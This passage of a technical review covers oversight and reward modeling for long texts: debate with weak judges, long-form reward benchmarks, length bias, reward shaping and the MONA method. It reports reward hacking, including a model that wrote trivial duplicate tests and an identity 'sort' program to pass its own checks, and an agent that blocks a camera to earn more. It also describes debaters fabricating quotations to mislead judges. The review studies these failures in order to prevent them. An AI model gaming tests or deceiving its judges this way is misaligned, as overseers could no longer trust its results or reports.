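Feedback can act as noise in training when the rater has read more of the text than the model has. Early in the book project, labelers often judged consecutive passages in one sitting. This saved time, but they remembered the earlier passages, so their choices could depend on details the model had never received.

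### Summaries and critiques written by models

Model-written summaries replace most of the reading. In the book project, they kept a set of three comparisons to 10 to 15 minutes, even for long sections. But Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed less when they considered the input summaries less coherent. The researchers would have liked to let labelers consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but decided against it because the models couldn't take in that much text and the labelers' task would have become harder. Access to the original would have helped labelers catch some of the errors that summaries introduce, such as a wrong birth year, but only if they had a reason to look.

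A critique points the rater to a specific fault instead. Li and colleagues' checker made 622 such reports on the 200 test stories. If each took two minutes to verify, a person could check them all in about 21 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read 200 stories of 8,000 words. The person could throw out the 72 false alarms and confirm up to 550 errors, far more than either writer found by reading, but would not find the errors the checker missed.

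Critiques can also mislead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models sometimes invented problems. A rater who has not read the text can reject an invented quotation by searching for it, but has more trouble noticing when the critic has misread a real one.

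### Debate over quoted passages

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose such misreadings. Two models read the full text and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, a person or a weaker model, sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

The quotations need checking, since a debater could make them up. According to the judge instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a program searches the article for every quotation after the debate, marking exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified. The judge is told not to trust unverified quotations.

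This arrangement works well for contradictions, because two short quotations can prove one. For Ana's story, a debater would quote the first sentence and the last. Debate can also handle abandoned plot lines, even though two quotations can't prove that a plot line was abandoned. If one debater claims that the story never explains the locked drawer, the other can refute this by quoting the explanation. If the other debater has read the whole story and quotes nothing, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. Slow pacing or a gradual change of tone is harder to show with quotations.

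If each debate took a judge ten minutes, 1,000 hours would be enough for 6,000 judgments about whole novels. Models would read the novels for the judges, so the time saved would be useful only if the models' arguments lead judges to the right answers.

Experiments with reading comprehension have tested this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used two-answer questions about stories that the judge could not see. The researchers also tested a judge who had only the question and answers, and another who had the whole story, to show how well a judge can do with no evidence and with all of it. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped in this setting. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies.

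*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained a model to win such debates, again with the story hidden from the judge. As the model got better at winning, judges who read its debates became more accurate, by a small but statistically significant amount. Arguments from only one side were less useful because the judge did not learn how strong the other answer was, could not compare arguments side by side, and was easier to exploit when nobody objected.

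In an earlier experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave human judges an argument for a correct answer and an argument for a wrong one, followed by a round of counterarguments. Previous work had found that a single round of arguments did not help, and adding the second round did not help either. Elasky and colleagues cite this work among evidence that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. This suggests that part of the gain in other experiments came from giving judges evidence they lacked, rather than from helping them reason about it. Someone judging a novel they haven't read mostly lacks evidence, so the experiments with hidden stories are the closer parallel. But those experiments used short texts and questions with known answers, and the question of which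 novel is better has no known answer.

Elasky and colleagues ran the latest of these experiments, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

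| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 compared with consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2, not significant |

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. This matters in training because a model rewarded for wrong work learns to repeat it. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a developer could save money by using a single critique.

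In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can easily test for both problems before using critiques to rate long texts. The developer can plant contradictions in a sample of novels, count how many the critic finds and the judge misses, and see whether the judge still accepts objections that the quoted passages do not support.

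## How reward models score texts longer than their training data

During reinforcement learning, a reward model has to score every text the policy writes, however long. Most reward models are trained on comparisons of answers a few hundred tokens long, so their scores for much longer texts are useful only if that training generalizes.

### Classifiers and generative judges

Reward models come in two main designs. One is the classifier already described, whose final layer outputs a score at the last token. Zang (2025) explains in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* that this layer computes the score from a list of numbers representing that token. Each token's list can include information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's list can reflect the whole text. The classifier scores each candidate separately,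 so it never compares two candidates passage by passage.

This design allows a classifier to catch a contradiction. When it processes Ana's call to her dead brother, it can use the sentence that reported his death. But it learns to lower the score for such a conflict only if its training includes comparisons in which the conflict made one answer worse.

The score is also useful only at the end of the text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that standard reward models give largely incoherent scores partway through a response, so a developer can't find the bad chapter in a novel by watching for a drop in the score.

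A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict in words, often after some reasoning. It can score one text at a time or select the best of several, but to select, it needs all the candidates in its input at once. In the writing tasks of Huang and colleagues' Long-form RewardBench, four candidates total about 9,000 tokens on average.

### Long-form RewardBench

Huang and colleagues collected five kinds of instructions: open-ended questions, questions to answer from retrieved documents, chat requests, writing tasks and mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each instruction from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept those above 7. More than 15 models wrote responses, and the researchers removed any under 200 tokens.

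The mathematics problems have known solutions, so a program could check which responses were correct. For the other four kinds, AI judges supplied the labels. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each instruction and scored the responses against them. The researchers picked one response at random as the "chosen" one, along with three lower-scoring responses. They kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the chosen response to each of the others. The paper reports 1,816 items in total, but its counts for the five subsets add up to 1,584.

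A reward model gets an item right only if it scores the chosen response above all three others. Random guessing would do this 25% of the time. Mathematics items have only two responses, so guessing would get 50% of those right and about 32% of all items. The leading scores are 74.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a small classifier, 74.6% for GPT-4.1 and 74.4% for Claude Opus 4. With this many items, the margin of error is about two points, so these differences are too small to rank the three models reliably.

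The generative judges got those scores by comparing responses and choosing one. When they scored one response at a time, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. They often gave several responses the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie with the preferred response as an error. Ties are a problem in training too, because equal scores don't train the policy to favor one text over the other.

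Generative judges did best on mathematics, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2% and most classifiers about 70%. The mathematics responses were also the longest in the benchmark, at about 6,000 tokens, so length alone did not prevent a judge that could work through the steps from scoring accurately.

### Is there a deficit on long text?

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do significantly worse on long-form text than on general text. Their results support this only when the comparison is with the original RewardBench.

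| Model | Design | Long-form RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | classifier | 74.4 | 76.1 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | classifier | 73.9 | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | classifier | 72.7 | 76.5 | 95.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | classifier | 69.9 | 75.3 | 94.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | generative | 69.0 | 64.7 | 84.2 |
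| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | classifier | 65.4 | 73.9 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | generative | 60.9 | 64.9 | 86.7 |

The 16 models with scores on all three benchmarks average 20 points lower on Long-form RewardBench than on RewardBench, but only about one point lower than on RewardBench 2. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from general requests, without focusing on long responses, and also found that models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

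Much of that drop may come from the format. RewardBench items have two responses to choose between, while most items in the newer benchmarks have four. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the right answer above three wrong ones only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

At least one classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, may be an exception. Huang and colleagues list it at 71.5% on their benchmark and 74.5% on RewardBench 2, but Malik and colleagues report 84.1% on RewardBench 2. If the higher figure is right, the model scores over 12 points lower on Huang and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks also cover different tasks, so similar averages don't prove that length has no effect, though they do show that the large deficit isn't specific to long text.

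The labels are another reason for caution, because on four of the five subsets a high score means agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-4o selected directly from four responses to a writing task, it picked the one labeled best only 56.9% of the time, even though the labels were based on its own scores. Judging by a list of criteria and judging the whole text evidently give different answers, and the benchmark treats the criteria-based answer as correct.

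### Errors planted at different depths

To isolate the effect of length, Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 respond to 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two versions of each response, inserting a false statement or harmful phrase into one and a similar but true or harmless sentence in the same place in the other. For example, one version of an article on bridges might give the wrong opening date for a bridge and the other the right date. The reward model should score the version without the false or harmful text higher.

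The number of insertions grew with length, from one in a 1,000-token response to eight in an 8,000-token response. The eight lengths together give 36 insertions per instruction for each error type, which matches the total of 7,200 pairs if each pair contains one error.

The researchers tested one model of each design. GPT-4o, the generative judge, was fairly accurate at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as responses grew. It missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end, a pattern earlier studies had found when language models answer questions about long documents. The accuracy of the classifier, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, changed less as length increased, but it was higher when the error came near the end.

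Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from the classifier's training. The two texts in a comparison begin with the same instruction and differ only after it, so a classifier learns to look for differences in the later part. Zang's experiment with another classifier fits this explanation. He divided each test sequence, prompt and response together, into ten parts and hid them one after another from the front. Accuracy barely changed until he had hidden 80% of the sequence, then dropped sharply. This doesn't show that the classifier ignored the openings of responses, since the first parts he hid were mostly the prompt, which both candidates shared.

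In training, such a bias would lower the policy's reward more for a mistake in the last chapter than for the same mistake in the first. But two models, both from 2024, are too few to show that all classifiers or all generative judges behave this way.

The planted errors, such as a false date or a harmful phrase, also differ from contradictions because a reward model can recognize them from one sentence and general knowledge. It then only has to account for that sentence when scoring thousands of tokens. To catch a contradiction, it has to connect two passages that may each read well and that, in stories, are often a quarter of the text apart. A classifier could catch every planted error and still give both versions of Ana's story the same score.

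The same design could test coherence. A researcher could change a character's eye color in one version of a story, keep it the same in the other, and vary how far back the color was first mentioned. Wan and Chen's judge detected planted contradictions between very distant passages, but it was instructed to look for them. A reward model without that instruction might not lower a story's score for such a contradiction.

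### Does the training data need to be long?

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model needs long training examples. They built 30,000 preference pairs in much the same way as the benchmark and divided them into four groups by length. They then fine-tuned classifiers and generative judges on each group and evaluated them on Long-form RewardBench.

The classifiers did about equally well whichever group they trained on. The generative judges tended to do better after training on longer texts, and those based on Qwen models did much better than those based on Llama models.

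Classifiers learned to rank longer texts as well from comparisons of shorter complete texts as from comparisons of longer ones, which is encouraging for short-task feedback. But the benchmark discards responses under 200 tokens, so even its shortest group may have contained few answers as short as those in older preference data. The training and test labels also came from the same kind of AI judging, so the classifiers may have learned which qualities those judges reward, such as thoroughness, which can be visible at any length. If few pairs differed in whether distant passages were consistent with each other, neither short nor long training examples taught the classifiers to check for this consistency.

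### Short answers to long documents

A reward model may also have to judge a short text against a long one, such as a new chapter against the 30 before it. This is the automated form of in-context segment feedback. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests something close to this. Its benchmark gives the reward model a question, a source document of up to 128,000 tokens, and two or more candidate answers. Automatic metrics for each task, such as word overlap with a reference summary, determine which answer is better.

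In a first test of four generative judges, all fell below 50% once the document reached 4,000 tokens, and Tang and colleagues describe this as near-random judgment. Their broader results on pairs of answers are more mixed:

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
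| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after long-context training | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so a score near zero means the judge usually failed to give a usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their choice when inputs were long. The two strongest judges did better at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000, which suggests the longest items were easier in some other way.

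To improve the judges, Tang and colleagues needed reliable verdicts about long documents. They had a strong model judge answers using only the passages relevant to each question, then restored the rest of the text and trained the judge to reach the same verdict from the full document. In a second stage, they trained it to prefer verdicts that matched the accompanying explanations. Qwen3-8B's average score across all lengths rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, though its score on the original RewardBench fell from 81.5% to 78.1%. Two classifiers gained only about two points from similar data, partly because they were already accurate.

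This method works when a few passages are enough to answer the question. A new chapter can conflict with any sentence in the earlier ones, so most of the task is choosing the relevant passages in advance. *S2L-RM* avoids long inputs in another way. A separate program checks the facts in each answer against a reference answer, and an ordinary short-context reward model then judges the answers that pass, with only a short query as input. This check wouldn't work for a novel in progress, which has no reference answer.

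### Tests on stories and writing requirements

Tests closer to creative writing give mixed results on which design is better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compares texts of similar objective quality, so the choice depends on subjective preference. Classifiers averaged 52.7%, barely above chance, while generative reward models that reasoned before choosing reached 81.8%.

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids subjective labels with WEval, a benchmark of 550 writing prompts that each have five requirements, such as a length limit or a point to cover. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one answer from the full prompt and four more from versions missing one, two, three and four requirements. An answer should rank lower the more requirements its prompt was missing. Human annotators put all five answers in the right order for 79.4% of prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for 78.7%, and two Skywork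 classifiers for 32.9% and 45.3%. A random order would be right less than 1% of the time.

The classifiers' problem was their training data rather than their design. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on pairs made by removing requirements, and it ordered 78.0% of the sets correctly. However, WEval tests whether a text follows its instructions, so a story that meets all five requirements but changes the murderer's name halfway through would still belong at the top of the ranking.

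*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for coherence. Its benchmark has 1,133 sets of four stories, and people verified which story in each set was best. In 265 sets, the best story stood out mainly for its coherence, according to scores from four AI models. Existing classifiers picked the best story in these sets between 15% and 52% of the time, and GPT-4o picked it 63.4% of the time.

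Some of the classifiers did worse than the 25% expected by chance. One reason is that a person wrote the best story in 509 of the 1,133 sets, and existing reward models tended to prefer stories written by models. Their low scores on coherence may therefore partly reflect a preference for a familiar style.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own classifier on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it scored 77.5% on coherence. In about 30,000 of those pairs, the worse story was a deliberately damaged version of the better one, for example with a new ending that didn't fit the plot. When they replaced these pairs with ordinary comparisons, the coherence score fell to 73.4%. When they replaced either of two other kinds of pairs, the score rose above 81%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 265 test sets, but they suggest that a reward model learns coherence best from pairs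 that differ in coherence.

| Test | Existing classifiers | Generative judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues: best of four long responses, or of two in mathematics (leading models) | 65–75% | 61–75% |
| *Beyond Correctness*: subjective writing preferences | 52.7% | 81.8% |
| Ren and colleagues: five answers in the right order | 33–45% | 61–79% |
| Xia and colleagues: best of four stories, coherence sets | 15–52% | 22–63% |

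### Length bias

A reward model can also appear to judge quality when it is partly measuring length. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) defines length bias as a systematic tendency to favor longer responses by mistaking wordiness for quality. In Long-form RewardBench, the chosen responses to writing tasks are on average about a third longer than the rejected ones. Huang and colleagues argue that this need not be a bias, since a longer response often contains more useful information. But a reward model could probably still beat chance on those items by picking the longer response.

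Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from quality using grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older classifier preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, preferred the correct answer less often when it was wordy, and sometimes chose the shorter incorrect answer instead.

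Developers can control length bias in several ways. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists length-balanced training data, explicit length penalties, and ODIN, which trains separate components for quality and length and then discards the length component. Kim and colleagues add training pairs designed to separate content from wordiness.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished classifier instead. They take the list of numbers from which the classifier computes its score, average it over wordy answers, and subtract the average over concise ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for wordiness. For each new text with list h, they remove the part that lies along p:

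h′ = h − (p · h) p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected list is (0, 4), and the score no longer depends on the first number. In the older classifier, the correction reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same researchers found a bias toward answers in certain positions. When they moved the correct option around in a multiple-choice list, accuracy varied by 2 to 28 percentage points, depending on the reward model. If a generative judge selects among several long texts, a developer can check for a similar bias by reordering the texts and repeating the comparison.

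*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can overshoot or redirect optimization pressure to other biases. Xia and colleagues' classifier may have acquired a new surface preference in this way. The stories it selected had more very short and very long sentences than the benchmark's own best stories, probably because such variation is typical of the human writing in its training data.

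Length bias in either direction is harmful for a novel because it rewards padding or an ending that comes before the plot is resolved. Pairs like those in the planted-error test avoid this problem because the two versions are almost the same length and differ in one sentence. If that sentence contradicted an earlier chapter in one version and agreed with it in the other, a reward model could not learn to rank the pair by length.

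## When a judgment of one part can stand for the whole

A rater who has read a novel's earlier chapters can judge the next one by its own quality or by its likely effect on the finished book. Suppose the second chapter of a detective story is a tense, well-written confession by the murderer. It may deserve 8 out of 10 as prose, but it gives away the mystery. A developer who trains a model on the prose score will get more chapters like it. Training on a score for the chapter's effect on the book would discourage such chapters, but the rater would have to predict how the book will turn out.

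### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for such forecasts, as set out by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The state, s, is the situation at a given point (for a novel, the text so far). An action, a, is the next step, such as a chapter, and each step earns a reward, which may be zero. For a given policy:

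V(s) = the total reward to expect from s onward

Q(s, a) = the total reward to expect if the next step is a and the policy chooses every step after that

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the value of the state. A is the advantage of the step, or how much better the expected result is after that step than after the policy's average step from the same point. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also defines advantage relative to a particular policy, so the right forecast depends on who will write the rest. A subplot that a skilled novelist could resolve may lower the value of a draft that a weak model has to finish.

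The asterisk in V* and A* marks the best possible policy. No step can improve on the best one, so A* is zero for the best step and negative for every worse one.

### Scoring chapters by forecasts

Suppose a three-chapter story receives a reward only when it is finished, and the reward is its quality score out of 10. A rater who has read only the premise predicts a 5. The rater raises the prediction to 6 after the first chapter, then lowers it to 4 after a confession in the second. The third chapter reveals that the confession was false, and the finished story receives a 7.

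| Chapter | Forecast before | Forecast or result after | Score for the change | Score for prose alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | +3 | 8 |

The changes add up to 2, the difference between the original forecast and the result. If the forecasts are accurate, each change is that chapter's advantage. The prose scores are all 8, so they don't reflect the damage in chapter 2.

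A model can't raise its total reward by damaging a story and then repairing it, because a drop in score from 6 to 4 and a rise back to 6 cancel out. If the developer rewarded improvements but ignored setbacks, each round of damage and repair would earn 2 points. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known failures of extra rewards to schemes that lack this cancellation.

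They also proved a theorem about which extra rewards are safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. For a step from state s to state s′, add this to the reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding F leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. Over a whole trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential is zero once the task is over, all trajectories from the same start gain the same amount, −Φ(start), so their ranking stays the same.

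The chapter scores follow this rule, with the forecast as the potential. The third chapter's score is the story's reward of 7, plus the final potential of 0, minus the previous potential of 4, or +3.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy come out best, unless the developer knows more about the task. For example, if every chapter earns 8 points for its prose, adding a fourth chapter raises the total more than improving the finished story's quality from 0 to 7 would.

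### When the forecasts are wrong

The theorem allows any potential, including a bad forecast, but it assumes that training takes all later rewards into account. Suppose the rater doesn't notice that the confession spoils the mystery and forecasts an 8 after chapter 2 instead of a 4. The chapter scores become +1, +2 and −1. They still add up to 2, but chapter 2 gets a positive score despite causing the damage, and the penalty falls on chapter 3, where the damage shows.

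Now compare another version of chapter 2, which keeps the murderer's identity secret and leads to a better story:

| | With the confession | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast after chapter 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Score for chapter 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Quality of the finished story | 7 | 8 |
| Scores for chapters 2 and 3 together | +1 | +2 |

Training favors the confession if it credits a chapter only with that chapter's own score. Adding the scores that follow cancels out the mistaken forecast, so training favors the better version instead. But this correction works only if the rater judges the finished story accurately. A rater who never notices the problem will overrate the ending too, and no later score will correct the mistake.

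A developer can also deliberately prevent the cancellation. *World Potential Model* (2026) compares a trajectory whose potential is 1 at each of three points with one whose potential is 0, 0 and then 1. Its formula includes a constant ρ between 0 and 1, and the part of the total that depends on the potentials is 1 for the steady trajectory and ρ² for the late one. At ρ = 0.5, the late trajectory gets a quarter as much, although both reach the same final potential. At ρ = 1, only the final potential counts, so both get the same amount. In fiction, a setting below 1 would penalize a novel that seems aimless until its last chapter ties everything together.

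### Training from clips of one or two seconds

Early experiments with human feedback used parts far shorter than a chapter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips that lasted one to two seconds. A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

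The researchers fitted a reward model that scored each moment, assuming that raters prefer the clip with the higher total. Reinforcement learning then maximized the total over the agent's whole run. The raters didn't have to plan, because if they could recognize good running in a two-second clip, the algorithm could learn to keep it up.

Across the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot learned in under an hour to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task for which no reward function existed. Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

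Some raters apparently judged progress toward a goal as well as what had already been achieved. In the racing game Enduro, the true reward comes from passing other cars, which an agent rarely manages by random exploration. Raters tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, and agents trained on their choices beat an agent trained on the true reward with a standard method. The raters' choices gave the agent credit before it had achieved anything, much like a rise in the forecast for a story.

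The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. Raters needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the rating time grew in proportion to length. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which rating time grew this way. On the robot tasks, single frames worked much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons.

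These experiments show that feedback on isolated excerpts can teach behavior that lasts much longer than the excerpt. But they mostly involved tasks where good performance over a whole run is close to the sum of good moments, each visible in a clip. Running is like this, and clear prose is to some extent, but a consistent plot isn't, because two chapters can each deserve full marks and still contradict each other.

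### Summed reward or regret

Knox and colleagues disputed the assumption that raters prefer the clip with the higher total reward. They proposed that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behavior, which they call regret. Write S for the sum of the rewards in a clip and G for its regret:

Summed reward: P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁))

Regret: P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(G₁ − G₂))

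G is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps in the clip, or minus the sum of their optimal advantages. If chance plays no part in what each step leads to, this simplifies to:

G = V*(start) − (S + V*(end))

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1 point. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the first formula predicts that raters will split evenly. The clip toward the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the clip in which the agent moves toward the goal.

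To test the formulas, the researchers taught people recruited online the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Fifty people who understood the task gave 1,812 preferences between short segments. Regret described these preferences better than summed reward did, but neither formula predicted individual choices well. Under the same penalty used to fit a reward model, where lower is better, regret scored 0.57 and summed reward 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to the choice a person actually made was 57% under regret and 54% under summed reward.

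Reward functions learned with the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from. With enough preferences, both formulas worked.

Other researchers use intermediate or related formulas. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model in which raters compare S + V*(end), the reward so far plus the reward still to come. For two versions of the same chapter, this gives the same probabilities as the simplified regret formula, because V*(start) is equal for both and cancels out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people often prefer an unfinished segment because they expect it to continue well, even if it has earned nothing so far. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret formula assumes raters know or can estimate the advantage of each step, and proposes a model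 between summed reward and regret.

That objection is serious for long texts. The people in the delivery game could see the whole map, but a rater with one page of a novel can't see where the plot is going. The rater may try to judge the page's effect on the book and end up judging the prose instead.

When two finished texts are written from the same prompt, the difference in regret equals the difference in reward because no more reward can be earned after the end. The dispute therefore doesn't arise in this case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates preferences over whole trajectories partly for this reason, though it acknowledges that shorter segments would make credit assignment easier.

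### Mistaking advantage for reward

If raters judge by regret but the developer assumes summed reward, the reward model learns something close to the optimal advantage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the developer then uses this advantage as an ordinary reward. If the advantage is learned perfectly, the best policies stay the same. The reward is also easy to learn from, because the best step at every point is the one with the highest immediate score. Ng and colleagues had already recommended V* as a potential for reward shaping, and shaping the true reward with it produces exactly this advantage.

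Errors in the learned advantage can keep an agent from finishing a task or make it finish too soon. Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences in score, so a reward model that gives every step 1 point too many fits the preferences just as well. An agent that can return to an earlier position will then circle to collect points. If every step scores too low, the agent will try to end the task early. The researchers tested this in small grid worlds by comparing an agent that added up the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring step each time. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the total score available from circling predicted which agent would do better.

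In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, all episodes had a fixed length, so a constant error in the reward made no difference. But novels vary in length. If a reward model overrates every chapter by half a point, a sixty-chapter novel gains 30 points and a twenty-chapter one only 10, so the model writing the novel learns to put off the ending.

Training for chat models avoids this problem by treating each reply as a separate task, with no credit for later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, since rewards in a conversation should accumulate. It makes sense if the scores are advantages, because a good estimate of a reply's advantage already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is an interpretation of the method, and they did not test whether people who rate chat replies think that far ahead.

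### Teaching raters to look ahead

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge segments. In one experiment, they showed each segment's regret or summed reward next to it, without telling participants to use the number. In another, they taught people to calculate one of the two, let them practice with feedback, and then collected 50 preferences from each person. Both methods moved people's choices significantly toward the measure they were shown or taught.

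People learned to judge segments of the delivery game by either summed reward or regret, then rated segments from a different game with a spaceship. Those who had learned summed reward still applied it, but those who had learned regret followed the regret formula no better than people with no such training. The researchers suspect fatigue, since learning both regret and a new game is demanding and participants reported more trouble concentrating.

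Changing only the question also had an effect, though not in every setting. A developer therefore can't assume that asking "Which chapter is better?" will make raters consider the whole book. Asking which chapter leaves the book in a better position would at least make the criterion clear, but raters would still need to know the plot.

### Foresight from an overseer

If a rater's score for a step already includes the step's effect on the future, the training algorithm doesn't have to look ahead. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used this idea as a safety measure at Google DeepMind.

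They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. Some hacks take several steps that look harmless one by one. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds these because it passes credit back from the final reward to the steps that prepared for it. MONA removes that connection:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose a to maximize r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

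MONA: choose a to maximize r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the step led to. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the model does at least as well as the expert.

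In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

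After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting the gap in the scoring. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model was scored the same way, except that its tests earned no credit for making the program easier to write. It kept writing more varied tests, and its program sorted the list. It scored lower on the training reward but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

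Another experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. They calculated the approval as the value of each state under a policy that behaved as intended, and in some runs they added random noise to simulate a poor overseer.

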